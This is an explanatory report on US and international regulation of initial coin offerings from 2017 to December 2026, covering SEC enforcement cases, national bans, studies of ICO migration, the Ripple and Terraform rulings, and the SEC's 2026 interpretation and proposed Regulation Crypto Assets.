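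The law firm BCLP's *SEC Puts SAFT Issuers On Notice (Again)* (2020) counted this as the second ruling against a SAFT sale in a year. The Telegram ruling is more far-reaching because Telegram never sold to the public itself and relied on its investors to do so. An issuer might avoid Kik's mistake by leaving a long gap between its private and public sales, but to avoid Telegram's it would have to finish the network first or sell to people who wanted to keep the tokens.

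Kik agreed to a $5 million penalty in October 2020. Judge Hellerstein's ruling did not depend on whether Kik had kept its promises, though he noted that 57 apps had let users earn or spend Kin and that Kin ranked third among cryptocurrencies by blockchain activity, excluding trading.

### Delays, penalties and refunds

The table below measures the lag from the end of each sale to the SEC's first public action.

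| Issuer | Sale | First public action | Lag in months | Raised | Penalty (share of sum raised) | What buyers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munchee | Oct–Nov 2017 | Dec 2017 | 1 | $60,000 | None | Everything |
| Paragon | Aug–Oct 2017 | Nov 2018 | 13 | $12 million | $250,000 (2.1%) | About 1.4% |
| Airfox | Aug–Oct 2017 | Nov 2018 | 13 | $15.4 million | $250,000 (1.6%) | About 21%, including interest |
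| Gladius | Late 2017 | Feb 2019 | About 14 | $12.7 million | None | Refunds promised, but company closed |
| Block.one | June 2017–June 2018 | Sept 2019 | 15 | $4.1 billion | $24 million (0.6%) | No refund ordered |
| Telegram | Jan–Mar 2018 | Oct 2019 | 19 | $1.7 billion | $18.5 million (1.1%) | About 71% |
| Kik | June–Sept 2017 | June 2019 | 20 | $99 million | $5 million (5%) | No refund ordered |
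| Enigma | 2017 | Feb 2020 | 25 or more | $45 million | $500,000 (1.1%) | Refunds on claim |

Buyers' recoveries depended much more on whether the issuer still had the money than on the penalty. Munchee's buyers got everything back because SEC staff contacted the company on the second day of its sale. Telegram's buyers recovered most of their money, partly because their contracts already entitled them to any unspent funds if the network missed its deadline. Even so, Telegram had spent $405 million by January 2020, and the SEC could have prevented much of that spending by suing soon after it first made contact. Telegram's buyers were 175 wealthy investors, the people who needed protection least, while the public buyers of Paragon tokens got almost nothing.

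The cases were also a weak deterrent. CoinDesk's *Now More Than Ever SEC Is Scrutinizing Unregistered Token Offerings* counted 27 completed ICOs that the SEC had charged between 2016 and the end of January 2020, including frauds. The tracker ICObench listed almost 5,700 projects, so the SEC had charged about one in 210. Many of the rest had raised nothing or had little connection with the United States. If about 17% were American, as Dell'Erba's figures suggest, the SEC had charged closer to one in 36 American projects. Its cases covered a larger share of the money raised, since Block.one alone accounted for about 15% of the $27 billion that ICObench recorded.

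Suppose an American issuer raised $15 million and had a 3% chance of having to pay about $3.5 million in refunds and penalty, as Airfox did. Its expected cost was about $105,000, or 0.7% of the money raised. This leaves out legal fees and the risk of losing the business, which worried serious founders more than the fine. But a founder who cared mainly about the money had little reason to register.

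It was hard to predict whom the SEC would pursue. The securities lawyer Mark Hunter told CoinDesk that the choice of cases was "more art than science", and that the location of the victims and the "press-worthiness" of a project seemed to matter.

### "Regulation by enforcement"

Issuers and their lawyers complained that the SEC was making policy through lawsuits instead of writing rules. Sikora and colleagues described growing frustration in the market that the SEC addressed one aspect of the law at a time, case by case. One of their examples was EtherDelta, a trading platform whose founder, Zachary Coburn, settled in November 2018 for a total of $388,000. The SEC decided that at least some of the tokens on EtherDelta were securities but gave no analysis, so other platforms could not tell which tokens to remove. Most issuers also settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so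 judges rarely tested its reasoning.

Hester Peirce, one of the SEC's five commissioners, made the same complaint, arguing that the registration rules did not fit a network whose tokens had to reach many users before it could work. In February 2020 she proposed a safe harbor that would let a development team distribute tokens without registration for three years while it built the network. The team would have had to publish its code and its plans, and the antifraud rules would still have applied. After the Telegram settlement she asked in a speech whom the SEC had protected by stopping the launch.

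SEC officials replied that the law was long-standing and clear. When announcing the Airfox and Paragon settlements, Stephanie Avakian, Peikin's co-director, said the SEC had "made it clear" that companies issuing securities through ICOs must follow existing rules. Robert Cohen, who ran the SEC's cyber unit, said almost the same about Gladius three months later.

Kik made the issuers' complaint in court, arguing that the term "investment contract" was unconstitutionally vague when applied to its tokens. The argument had some support, since the SEC had written no rules for cryptocurrencies before the Kin sale, and Hellerstein wrote that he was deciding "without benefit of direct precedent". He still rejected the defence, holding that the Howey test and the decades of cases applying it gave Kik fair notice, and that the government did not have to warn each possible offender.

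I think Hellerstein was right about notice.

Kik told investors in its SAFT that the right they were buying was an unregistered security, and Munchee had cited the Howey test in its white paper. Issuers who advertised a rising price for an unfinished product could have seen that the test applied to them.

The complaint about how to comply was much stronger. Registered tokens could not trade on the exchanges where tokens traded, and Airfox gave this as its reason for abandoning a project that it had registered as the SEC asked. JD Supra's *Key Takeaways from the Telegram Decision* criticised the SEC for doing too little to help people who wanted to issue and trade tokens legally. The SEC could have approved suitable exchanges or adapted its disclosure forms, but it told issuers to register and left them with tokens that hardly anyone could use.

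### What ended the boom

Monthly ICO fundraising peaked at $3.45 billion during 2018 and was down to $18 million by early 2019, according to ICObench figures cited by CoinDesk. CoinDesk credited the SEC's "strong enforcement" with making investors more cautious, but the dates do not fit this explanation well. When fundraising peaked, the SEC had brought only one registration-only case against an ICO issuer, Munchee, and it had ended without a penalty. The first penalties in such cases came in November 2018, after most of the fall had happened. Ether was already below $200 by then, down from about $1,400 in January.

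The number of cases did not track fundraising closely. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* dates the increase in SEC activity to mid-2017, when ICOs were taking off, and fundraising kept growing for another year. National Law Review's *Blockchain Litigation Year in Review* found that blockchain investment rose in 2018 and fell in 2019, while the number of enforcement actions was about the same in both years.

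The fall in ether's price explains much of the drop in fundraising, but not all of it. Ether lost about nine tenths of its value between mid-January and the end of 2018, which could have cut fundraising in dollars by a factor of about ten. ICObench's figures fell by a factor of about 190. Even if the price accounts for a full tenfold drop, issuers were raising about 95% less ether. A single giant sale may have inflated the peak month, which would account for part of the remaining drop. Bad results probably explain much of the rest, since most tokens were losing money for anyone who bought them on an exchange. Issuers who sold their ether to pay salaries also helped push its price down, so the price was not a wholly separate cause.

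Public cases also understate SEC pressure. Cornerstone Research leaves subpoenas out of its count, and the SEC was in contact with Telegram months before the peak. Lawyers who knew of such inquiries may have told clients to exclude Americans or to sell only to accredited investors. To separate this effect from that of the price, a study would need more than timing. It could compare sales open to Americans with similar sales in the same months that excluded them.

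Enforcement probably mattered more in preventing a second boom. Ether passed its 2018 peak in early 2021, but open sales to the American public like those of 2017 largely did not return. By then the Telegram and Kik rulings had removed the most popular legal workaround, and an issuer planning a large sale had to expect that a court might stop it before it delivered the tokens.

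## National bans, friendly jurisdictions and the movement of ICOs, 2017 to 2021

Anyone with an internet connection could buy a token, so an issuer worried about the SEC could set up in another country and sell from there. But within ten weeks of the DAO report, China and South Korea had banned ICOs. Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland applied their existing laws, while Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein worked on new ones to attract business. A 2026 study finds a large shift of ICOs to Europe, though most of the estimated shift comes from how the study measures growth.

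### Bans in China and South Korea

On 4 September 2017 seven Chinese agencies, including the central bank and the securities regulator, declared ICOs illegal with immediate effect. Cruz, Dzierniejko and colleagues (2017), in *China Shuts Down ICO Market*, translate the agencies' description of a token sale as "an unauthorized and illegal public financing activity" that involves crimes such as fraud and pyramid schemes. The ban applied regardless of what a token was for or how its issuer had advertised it, the factors that decided Munchee's case in the United States.

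According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China issues announcement to ban fundraising through token offerings* (2017), the agencies also required issuers that had already finished their sales to make arrangements to protect buyers, such as refunding them, and threatened to punish past violations as well as new ones. The timing favoured buyers, because a team that had sold tokens that summer probably still held most of the ether, whereas Paragon owed its American refunds after it had spent nearly everything.

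Much of the ban's force came from its rules for intermediaries. Trading platforms could no longer exchange tokens for yuan, trade them or set their prices, and banks and payment companies could not open accounts for ICOs or clear their transactions. The Law Library of Congress' *Regulation of Cryptocurrency in Selected Jurisdictions* (2018) notes that officials could also shut down a platform's website, remove its app from app stores and suspend its business licence. On 15 September officials in Beijing reportedly summoned the heads of the city's exchanges and told them to stop registering customers and to set a date for ending all trading. In 2013, by contrast, the government had kept banks out of bitcoin but left citizens free to trade it online.

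South Korea's Financial Services Commission followed with a ban on 29 September. Quartz reported that it covered "all forms of initial coin offerings", whatever their technology or name. The commission's vice chairman, Kim Yong-beom, said that money had flooded in "an unproductive and speculative direction", according to SiliconANGLE's *South Korea is the latest country to ban initial coin offerings* (2017). The commission also pointed to recent arrests. CoinDesk's *South Korean Regulator Issues ICO Ban* reported that companies selling fake cryptocurrencies had taken 25 billion won ($22 million) from about 1,000 people.

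Under a ban, officials don't have to decide which tokens are securities, and they can act before a sham project has collected any money. But a ban also stops honest teams from raising money, and if Satis Group's figures for 2017 are roughly right, it blocks far more genuine fundraising than fraud.

### Existing law in Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland

The day after China's announcement, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission said that tokens might be "securities" under the city's existing ordinance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulators around the world become more vocal regarding the potential risks* (2017) mentions similar statements from Canada, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, among others.

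The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, said in August 2017 that an issuer had to follow securities law if its token worked like a share, a debt or a stake in a fund. In November it published a guide with worked cases. In one, a company sells tokens to build a platform for renting out computing power, and holders can use the tokens only to pay for that service. The guide concludes that securities law does not apply. The SEC could have reached the opposite result if the company had also advertised a rising price, as Munchee did. Singapore looked mainly at the rights a token carried, which an issuer's lawyers could settle before the sale.

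The Swiss regulator, FINMA, published guidelines on 16 February 2018 that sorted tokens into three categories:

| Category | What it is for | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment token | Paying for goods or services, or transferring value | Not a security, but money-laundering rules apply |
| Utility token | Access to an application or service | Not a security if holders can already use it when it is issued and it has no investment purpose |
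| Asset token | A claim on the issuer, such as a share of future earnings | Security |

A token could fall into more than one category, and FINMA treated a right to receive tokens later as a security. Most utility tokens of 2017 gave access to products that did not exist yet, so they would probably have counted as securities under Swiss as well as American rules. The consequences were milder in Switzerland, where a company needed no securities licence from FINMA to offer its own tokens, even if they were securities. Company law could still require a prospectus if the tokens resembled shares or bonds.

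Before a sale, Swiss issuers could also get a no-action letter from FINMA, in which the regulator confirms that it sees no reason to act on the facts described. Asking for one was common by early 2018, according to Schellenberg Wittmer (2018), a Swiss law firm. The SEC's staff did not issue one for a token sale until April 2019, after the boom was over.

### Laws written to attract issuers

Malta's government promoted the country as the "blockchain island" to attract the industry, and parliament passed the Virtual Financial Assets Act in 2018. According to the Law Library of Congress, the Act required an ICO issuer to be a Maltese legal entity and to appoint an approved agent, typically a lawyer, accountant or auditor. The agent checked that the issuer was fit to do business and submitted the issuer's white paper to the Malta Financial Services Authority, whose approval lasted six months.

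The Act required much of what buyers in 2017 had lacked. A white paper had to state the total number of tokens, how the issuer would spend the money, any minimum or maximum for the sale, and how buyers could recover their money if the sale missed its minimum. Anyone who intentionally or through gross negligence put a false statement in the white paper, on a website or in an advertisement had to compensate people who lost money because of it. Breaking the Act could lead to a fine of €10 million, or three times the profit, and six years in prison. Malta exempted tokens that holders could use only on one platform or a small group of platforms, but if holders could convert a token into another kind of asset, the Act treated it as that asset. A token designed for trading on exchanges was therefore unlikely to escape regulation.

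Malta still got a reputation as a haven. Biedermann and Moncada (2024), in *Islands unchained*, trace the label to writers who had studied tax havens. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put Malta on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring in 2021 and removed it in 2022. Biedermann and Moncada, who both work at the University of Malta, link the listing to a corruption case involving senior politicians. They argue that the Act complied with EU money-laundering law and resembled the EU's later crypto rules. Their argument is a good defence of what the Act required, but it is less informative about how strictly the authority supervised the firms it licensed.

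These laws came late. Malta's authority issued its rules for agents in October 2018, when ICO fundraising had fallen far below its peak. The Law Library of Congress compared 46 jurisdictions in April 2019 and found that Gibraltar had a law for blockchain service providers, such as exchanges, but had only proposed rules for token sales. Liechtenstein's law was also still a proposal then, and took effect in January 2020. An issuer that moved to one of these places in 2017 was relying on the government's goodwill and the absence of rules.

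### How an issuer chose a legal home

An ICO issuer could choose its jurisdiction cheaply because it had no factory or shops to move. The founders set up a legal entity in the chosen country, with some local directors. That entity published the sale terms, specified the law and court for disputes, and received the ether. It then paid a development company, often owned by the founders and based where they lived, to write the software. Buyers could be anywhere. If the founders' lawyers were worried about a country, the terms excluded its residents, and the website might block internet addresses from there.

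Many issuers chose a Swiss foundation. A foundation has no shareholders and must use its assets for a stated purpose under the supervision of a public authority, which suited projects that described their networks as belonging to their users. The Cayman Islands charged companies no income tax, and as late as April 2019 its regulator had published no guidance on tokens.

Tezos, a blockchain project, raised ether and bitcoin worth about $232 million in July 2017 through a foundation in the Swiss canton of Zug. Its founders, Arthur and Kathleen Breitman, controlled an American company that owned the code. The sale terms called the payments donations and treated the sale as taking place in Alderney, a small island in the English Channel. The foundation gave the founders legal distance from the sale, but its president controlled the money. Within months the Breitmans were in a public dispute with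 the president, and the network did not launch until mid-2018.

An issuer's legal home determined which company law, taxes and licensing rules applied to it, but the law in its buyers' countries still applied too. Block.one was a Cayman company whose terms barred Americans from buying its tokens, but some bought them anyway, which gave the SEC grounds for its case.

### ICOs elsewhere after the Asian bans

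Nine days after China's ban, Yicai Global's *ICO regulations tighten overseas as UK FCA highlights associated risks* reported that several Chinese platforms were considering moving their projects abroad, but that regulators there were less than welcoming.

Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, in *Ban, Boom, and Echo! Entrepreneurship and Initial Coin Offerings* (2022), studied what happened in the rest of the world. They expected founders there to rush out ICOs before their own governments copied the bans, and they expected the bans to damage the reputation of ICOs over time. They used quarterly data from the tracker ICObench from mid-2015 to September 2019, leaving out China and South Korea. Their sample contains 3,838 ICOs. The regressions cover up to 108 countries and control for bitcoin's price, Google searches, news coverage, national income and other factors.

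After the bans, the number of ICOs in other countries rose by 83%, adjusting for the earlier trend and control variables, and then fell by 21% a quarter. The number that ICObench's experts had rated 2 or lower out of 5 rose by 133% and then fell by 45% a quarter, while the number of highly rated ones held steady. The amount of money raised did not jump significantly. Bellavitis and colleagues conclude that the bans caused a surge of poor projects and eventually cleaned up the market.

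The evidence for the rush is weak. The variable for the bans is zero in every country before the third quarter of 2017 and one afterwards, so there are no unaffected countries for comparison. The SEC published the DAO report in that same quarter, and the biggest months of the boom were just beginning. Controlling for bitcoin's price and public interest removes some of this, but the estimate still includes the effect of any other worldwide change. When Bellavitis and colleagues checked the result with a different statistical method, the rise in the number of ICOs shrank to about 36% and was no longer statistically significant.

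The evidence that poor projects led the rush is weaker still. The estimated jump was larger for highly rated projects, at about 183%, but the estimate was imprecise and narrowly missed statistical significance. The average rating did not change measurably just after the bans. It later rose by about 2.5% a quarter, and the researchers checked that this did not come from a change in who was doing the rating. The evidence for this later improvement is more convincing than the evidence for the rush, though the collapsing market could have driven out weak projects even without China's ban.

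Because the study counts ICOs by country and does not follow individual projects, it cannot show whether Chinese or Korean teams moved.

### Europe's extra ICOs

Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, asked whether the DAO report pushed ICOs to Europe, where regulators had taken no comparable step in mid-2017. They combined a research database with tracker records, white papers and press releases, and counted 2,276 ICOs from January 2014 to December 2021. Dividing the world into eight regions and the period into 96 months gave them 768 region-months. Their main model is:

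ICOs in a region in a month = the region's usual level + an effect common to all regions that month + β × (1 for Europe from July 2017 on, otherwise 0) + error

Here β measures how many more ICOs a month Europe gained than the other regions did on average. The estimate is 13.88 (standard error 6.63), statistically significant at the 5% level. It drops to 5.66 without the main European hubs, which are Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar. Europe had launched only 2.6 ICOs a month before the DAO report, so 13.88 looks like a very large migration.

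The same number comes out of simple averages:

| | Before July 2017, per month | From July 2017, per month | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.60 | 18.67 | 16.07 | 7.2 times |
| Average of the seven other regions | 0.49 | 2.68 | 2.19 | 5.4 times |
| Difference | | | 13.88 | |

Sharma and colleagues rely on the common monthly effect to remove the worldwide ICO boom. But that effect subtracts the same number of ICOs from every region, while a boom usually multiplies each region's existing number. Suppose Europe launches four ICOs a month and another region launches one, and then both grow tenfold. Europe gains 36 and the other region gains nine, so the model estimates 27 extra European ICOs a month, even though no ICOs have moved and Europe's share is still 80%.

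Something very similar happened in the real data. Europe launched 109 of 254 ICOs before July 2017, or 43%, and 1,008 of 2,022 afterwards, or 50%. If its share had stayed at 43%, Europe would have launched about 868 ICOs in the later period, and the calculation in the table would still have given about 10.9 extra ICOs a month, nearly four fifths of the estimate. The increase in Europe's share accounts for about 140 ICOs over four and a half years, or 2.6 a month.

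Sharma and colleagues also ran the model on the logarithms of the ICO counts, which compares growth rates instead of numbers. The coefficient was 0.887, which would mean that European ICOs grew about 2.4 times as much as those elsewhere. But many regions had months without any ICOs, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every count. This understates growth in regions with few ICOs. A region that goes from 0.5 ICOs a month to 2.5 has grown fivefold, but with one added it goes from 1.5 to 3.5, a 2.3-fold increase. Europe's larger counts are much less affected. Even if Europe's share had stayed at 43%, applying the same transformation to the averages in the table would give a coefficient of about 0.56.

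A third version, a Poisson model, needs no such adjustment because it works with proportional growth and can handle zeros. Its estimate of 0.280 means that the number of ICOs grew by a factor 32% larger in Europe than elsewhere. The plain totals show a similar gap, with Europe's count rising 9.2-fold between the two periods and the rest of the world's 7.0-fold. The result is statistically significant, so Europe probably gained some ground, though far less than the headline estimate implies.

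The cause of the gain is also unclear. Sharma and colleagues repeated the estimate for each of the other regions as if it had been the one affected, and Europe's was the largest. With only eight regions, though, Europe would rank first by chance one time in eight. North America's estimate was slightly positive, at about 1.3, although an exodus from the United States should have lowered it. The later period also includes the Chinese and Korean bans and the Swiss guidelines, any of which could have helped Europe.

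The researchers say, for similar reasons, that their results do not establish causation. They cite the small number of regions, other events in crypto markets at the time, and location data that may reflect where a company was registered rather than where it worked. They are less cautious when they draw policy lessons, such as that enforcement by one country may shift risk elsewhere without reducing it. A 32% increase relative to other regions, with no clear cause, is weak support for that.

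### What moved, and what one country could enforce

Legal domiciles are more likely to have moved than teams or buyers. Sharma and colleagues assigned each ICO to the country of its registered entity where they could, and otherwise to its stated headquarters. By that rule Tezos was a European project, although an American company owned its code. Neither study tracked teams or buyers. ICOs continued in the United States after both the DAO report and the Asian bans. Bellavitis and colleagues counted 101 there in the last three months of 2017, their highest count for any country in any quarter.

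Moving the legal entity abroad gave limited protection from American courts. Tezos buyers brought a class action in California, and in August 2018 a federal judge refused to dismiss it despite the Swiss foundation and the clause about Alderney. The judge noted that the lead plaintiff had bought from the United States through a website that Arthur Breitman ran from California on a server in Arizona, and that the marketing had mainly targeted Americans. The case ended in a $25 million settlement. The Telegram order went further and stopped a foreign company from delivering tokens even to foreign buyers.

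Such orders work when the issuer has something to lose in the country that makes them. Telegram wanted American investors and a lawful launch, and the Tezos founders had American ties. When a seller ignores orders, as Dominic Lacroix did with PlexCoin, or the team is anonymous and abroad, the regulator has to work through local banks, exchanges and app stores instead.

China had far more power over those intermediaries than most countries did, but it did not try to regulate every foreign ICO. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the 2017 announcement was not meant for foreign issuers that did not target Chinese buyers. Residents who sought out foreign platforms were a harder problem, and by February 2018 the government was reportedly planning to block those platforms' websites. In 2021 the People's Bank of China still reported, in its *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual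 Currency Trading*, that trading and speculation had been "on the rise recently".

Eight Chinese authorities replaced that notice on 6 February 2026. On the same day, the securities regulator published guidelines for issuing tokens abroad that are backed by assets in China (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42*).

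## Court splits and new rules for token sales, 2020 to December 2026

Telegram and Kik sold their tokens directly to buyers who knew whom they were paying. But by 2020 many token holders had bought from strangers on exchanges, and it was unclear whether such a purchase could be an investment contract. Two judges in the same New York court gave opposite answers in July 2023. No appeals court resolved the question, because the SEC dropped or settled the cases that raised it. The agency gave its own answer in March 2026, and in August it proposed the first federal rules written for token sales.

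### Ripple

Ripple Labs, a payments company in San Francisco, did not hold an ICO in the usual sense. Its founders created 100 billion units of a token called XRP in 2012 and gave 80 billion to the company, which sold them gradually to pay for its business. The SEC sued Ripple and two of its executives in December 2020 for selling unregistered securities. Judge Analisa Torres ruled on 13 July 2023, and her answer depended on how Ripple had parted with each token:

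| How Ripple distributed XRP | Value | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with institutions such as hedge funds | $728.9 million | Securities |
| Anonymous sales on exchanges | $757.6 million | Not securities |
| Payments to employees and outside developers | $609 million | Not securities |

Ripple's sales of XRP to institutions met the Howey test. The institutions knew they were paying Ripple, which had told them it would work to increase demand for XRP. Ripple pooled their money, so their returns all depended on the company's success.

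Software matches buy and sell orders on an exchange, so a buyer could not tell whether the money went to Ripple or to another holder. Since 2017, Ripple's sales had made up less than 1% of XRP trading worldwide, so nearly all buyers were paying someone else. Many of them probably hoped the price would rise, but Torres did not think they could reasonably rely on Ripple's efforts as the institutions had. The employees and developers had paid no money. Torres did not rule on resales by other holders.

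The result is awkward because hedge funds got the protection of registration but small buyers did not. Companies also sell new shares anonymously through stock exchanges, and those buyers keep their protection because the Securities Act lists shares by name. A token has to pass the Howey test to count as a security, and that test looks for a scheme that ties the buyer to a promoter.

In August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay $125 million, about 17% of its institutional sales. The SEC had asked for about $2 billion. Both sides appealed. After the change of administration in 2025, the SEC and Ripple agreed to cut the penalty to $50 million and lift the injunction against further violations, but Torres twice refused to approve the changes. Both sides withdrew their appeals in August 2025, leaving the full penalty and the injunction in place.

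### Terraform and the cases against exchanges

Terraform Labs sold a token called Luna and a stablecoin, UST, which was supposed to stay at one dollar because holders could always swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna. Both collapsed in May 2022, and holders lost about $40 billion. The SEC sued the company and its co-founder Do Kwon in February 2023.

Judge Jed Rakoff refused to dismiss the case against Terraform on 31 July, 18 days after the Ripple ruling. He explicitly declined to distinguish between tokens based on how they were sold. Terraform had told the public that it would use the money from sales to develop its products and make the tokens more valuable. He reasoned that someone who bought on an exchange could have believed this as easily as an institution could, and that Howey had not distinguished between buyers in this way.

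Torres asked whose promise came with the purchase, while Rakoff asked what the issuer had led the public to expect. Rakoff's approach fits the ICO market better, since promoters advertised to everyone and presented quick resale as an attraction. But he had to assume at that stage that the SEC's allegations were true, while Torres had a full record of evidence. Rakoff later ruled, in December 2023, that Terraform had sold unregistered securities.

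In April 2024, a jury found Terraform and Kwon liable for fraud. Terraform had falsely claimed that Chai, a Korean payment app, processed purchases on Terraform's blockchain. It had also credited its algorithm with restoring UST's price in 2021, although a trading firm had quietly bought large amounts of the coin to push the price back up. The company agreed to a judgment of about $4.5 billion but was already bankrupt, so the SEC could expect to collect little of it. Kwon pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

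The same disagreement then arose in cases against crypto exchanges. The SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American one, in June 2023 for running an unregistered securities exchange. Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the case proceed in March 2024 and, like Rakoff, saw no reason to treat purchases on an exchange differently from purchases made directly from the issuer. Three months later, in the SEC's case against Binance, Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington dismissed the claim about resales of Binance's token by others. In January 2025 Failla let Coinbase appeal before trial because judges disagreed on a question that would decide the case.

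### The SEC's change of course in 2025

The appeal never took place. On 27 February 2025, five weeks after President Trump took office, the SEC dropped the Coinbase case without a penalty and gave up the right to bring it again. It said the decision reflected its plan to reform its approach to crypto, not the merits of its claims. It also dropped its cases against two other exchanges, Kraken in March and Binance in May.

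A policy review had begun before the dismissals. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) dates it to 21 January 2025, when the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a Crypto Task Force. The task force, led by Hester Peirce, received more than 300 written submissions. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April, started "Project Crypto" in July to rewrite the SEC's rules.

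Schiffrin (2026), testifying to Congress for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said the SEC had abandoned crypto enforcement and in 2025 had brought its fewest cases overall in a decade. The SEC could have reviewed its policy without dropping its cases. It could have asked Failla to pause the Coinbase case, or let the appeals court decide the question that had split the judges. Either way, it could then have based its rules on a higher court's ruling instead of on its own reading of a test that judges apply differently.

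### The March 2026 interpretation

On 17 March 2026 the SEC published its interpretation with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator. The law firm Proskauer explains in *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* (2026) that agencies can issue an interpretation without first seeking public comment. That made it quick to issue, but it is less secure than a rule, and another law firm, Baker Donelson, notes in *A Potential Turning Point in Crypto Regulation* (2026) that it can still be challenged in court.

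The text in the Federal Register (2026) sorts tokens into five categories:

| Category | What it is | Security? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | The native token of a working network, valued for its use there and by supply and demand | No |
| Digital collectible | Art, game items, most meme coins | No |
| Digital tool | A token with a practical function | No |
| Stablecoin | A token meant to hold a steady value | Depends on its features |
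| Digital security | A share, bond or similar instrument recorded on a blockchain | Yes |

The SEC names 16 digital commodities, including bitcoin, ether, XRP and Tezos's token. This ends the uncertainty about ether that the 2017 DAO report left. The SEC also classes LBRY Credits as a digital commodity, although it won a case against their issuer in 2022 for selling them without registration. The company then shut down.

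The two positions are compatible because the SEC separates the token from the sale. In Howey, the security was the offer to sell an orange grove and run it for the buyer, not the grove itself. Similarly, a token that isn't a security becomes "subject to" an investment contract when its issuer attracts buyers by promising work that should earn them a profit.

Promises count only if the issuer or somebody acting for it makes them through its usual channels, such as a website, a white paper or an official social media account, and the buyer receives them by the time of the sale. Claims by enthusiastic holders don't count. The SEC's position on exchange purchases is closer to Rakoff's than to Torres's. A token resold on an exchange, whoever the seller is, stays tied to the investment contract for as long as a buyer would reasonably expect the issuer's promises still to apply.

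The tie ends when the issuer has done the work it promised, as it described that work. It also ends when buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer to finish, for instance after a clear public announcement that the project is over. Gladius's token would therefore have stopped being subject to securities law when the company closed. Its buyers could still have sued over the original unregistered sale or any false statements, but people who traded the token later would not have had that protection.

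The most doubtful part of the SEC's reading of the law is its treatment of vague promises. The SEC thinks a business plan with milestones, staff and funding probably creates an expectation of profit, while a vague promise with no workable plan probably does not. Suppose two teams sell tokens, one with a detailed plan and the other with only a promise to build "the future of finance". The first has probably sold a security and must register or find an exemption. The second may be outside securities law, including its antifraud rules, although its buyers know less. The SEC encourages issuers to describe their plans in detail, but this reading gives them a reason not to. Federal prosecutors could still charge the second team with wire fraud if it lied.

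### The proposed Regulation Crypto Assets

On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed a way for issuers who do make such promises to sell tokens legally. According to the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), the plan contains two exemptions from registration and a conditional safe harbor. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) describes the terms in detail. The larger exemption has two tiers, so an issuer would have three routes:

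| | Startup | Fundraising, Tier 1 | Fundraising, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most an issuer could raise | $5 million over four years | $20 million in 12 months | $75 million in 12 months |
| Who could use it | A company, an individual or a group | Companies formed and mainly run in the United States | Same as Tier 1 |
| SEC review before the sale | No | Yes | Yes |
| Financial statements | None | Unaudited | Audited |
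| Most a non-accredited person could invest | No limit | 10% of income or net worth, whichever is greater | Same as Tier 1 |

All three routes would allow advertising, sales to the general public and immediate resale, the features of ICOs that the older exemptions mostly restricted. The median ICO that raised any money took in less than $4 million, so more than half of those ICOs would have fitted within the startup route's limit. Airfox, Paragon and Gladius would have fitted under the Tier 1 cap and Enigma under the Tier 2 cap. Kik, Telegram and Block.one raised too much for any route.

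Issuers would have to cover ten topics, many of which the white papers of 2017 left out. The topics include the location of the source code, insiders' holdings and lockups, the power to create new tokens, and who can change the smart contract. The issuer would have to separate what exists from what it plans and keep the disclosure consistent with its advertising.

Startup issuers would publish this information on their own websites, however, and file only a short notice with the SEC. An issuer could still change the page later without leaving an official copy of the earlier version, as Aditus did with its white paper. The SEC could easily close this gap by requiring issuers to file the disclosure itself.

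Under the safe harbor, an issuer that had finished or permanently stopped its promised work, and intended to make no new promises, could certify this on a public form and give its reasons. The SEC would then treat the token as free of the investment contract. Issuers could also use the form for tokens they had sold years earlier, even if they had not relied on either exemption.

Charltons Quantum traces part of the proposal to Peirce's February 2020 speech, "Running on Empty", which set out her three-year safe harbor. The startup exemption keeps her fixed period without registration, but extends it to four years and adds the $5 million cap. Peirce tied the end of the period to whether the network had matured. Under the 2026 proposal, the issuer only needs to have completed or dropped what it promised. That is easier to check against a document, but it lets an unfinished network leave the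 regime.

### The case for and against the proposal

Supporters say the old system offered honest issuers no practical way to comply. Uyeda described "a bureaucratic runaround" for those who tried to register (Randall, 2026, *Atkins*). Airfox's experience supports him. It registered its token, then gave up because the token could not trade freely. Davis Polk praises the disclosure topics for suiting tokens and the three routes for matching the burden to the size of the sale. Ripple also backs the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Ripple Urges SEC to Finalize Crypto Proposal With Trading Clarifications* (2026).

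But the proposal doesn't solve the problem that stopped Airfox, because it doesn't cover exchanges. A platform that lists a token before the issuer certifies that its work is done may still have to register as a securities exchange. Even after the issuer certifies, the SEC could dispute the certification, and private buyers or states could argue that the token was still a security. Davis Polk points out that exchanges would get no clear protection for relying on the certification, and that identical tokens might have different legal histories that nobody can see when they trade. The firm would prefer to drop the Howey test from crypto regulation and define covered tokens by objective features.

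Critics worry more about small buyers. States and watchdog groups called the SEC's crypto offering plan dangerous and asked the agency to withdraw it, while the industry asked for higher limits, according to Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*. The comment period closed on 20 October. In late November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures, which they said would weaken investor protection and create loopholes, according to Ishtiaque's *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight* (2026). The SEC had not adopted a final rule by early December.

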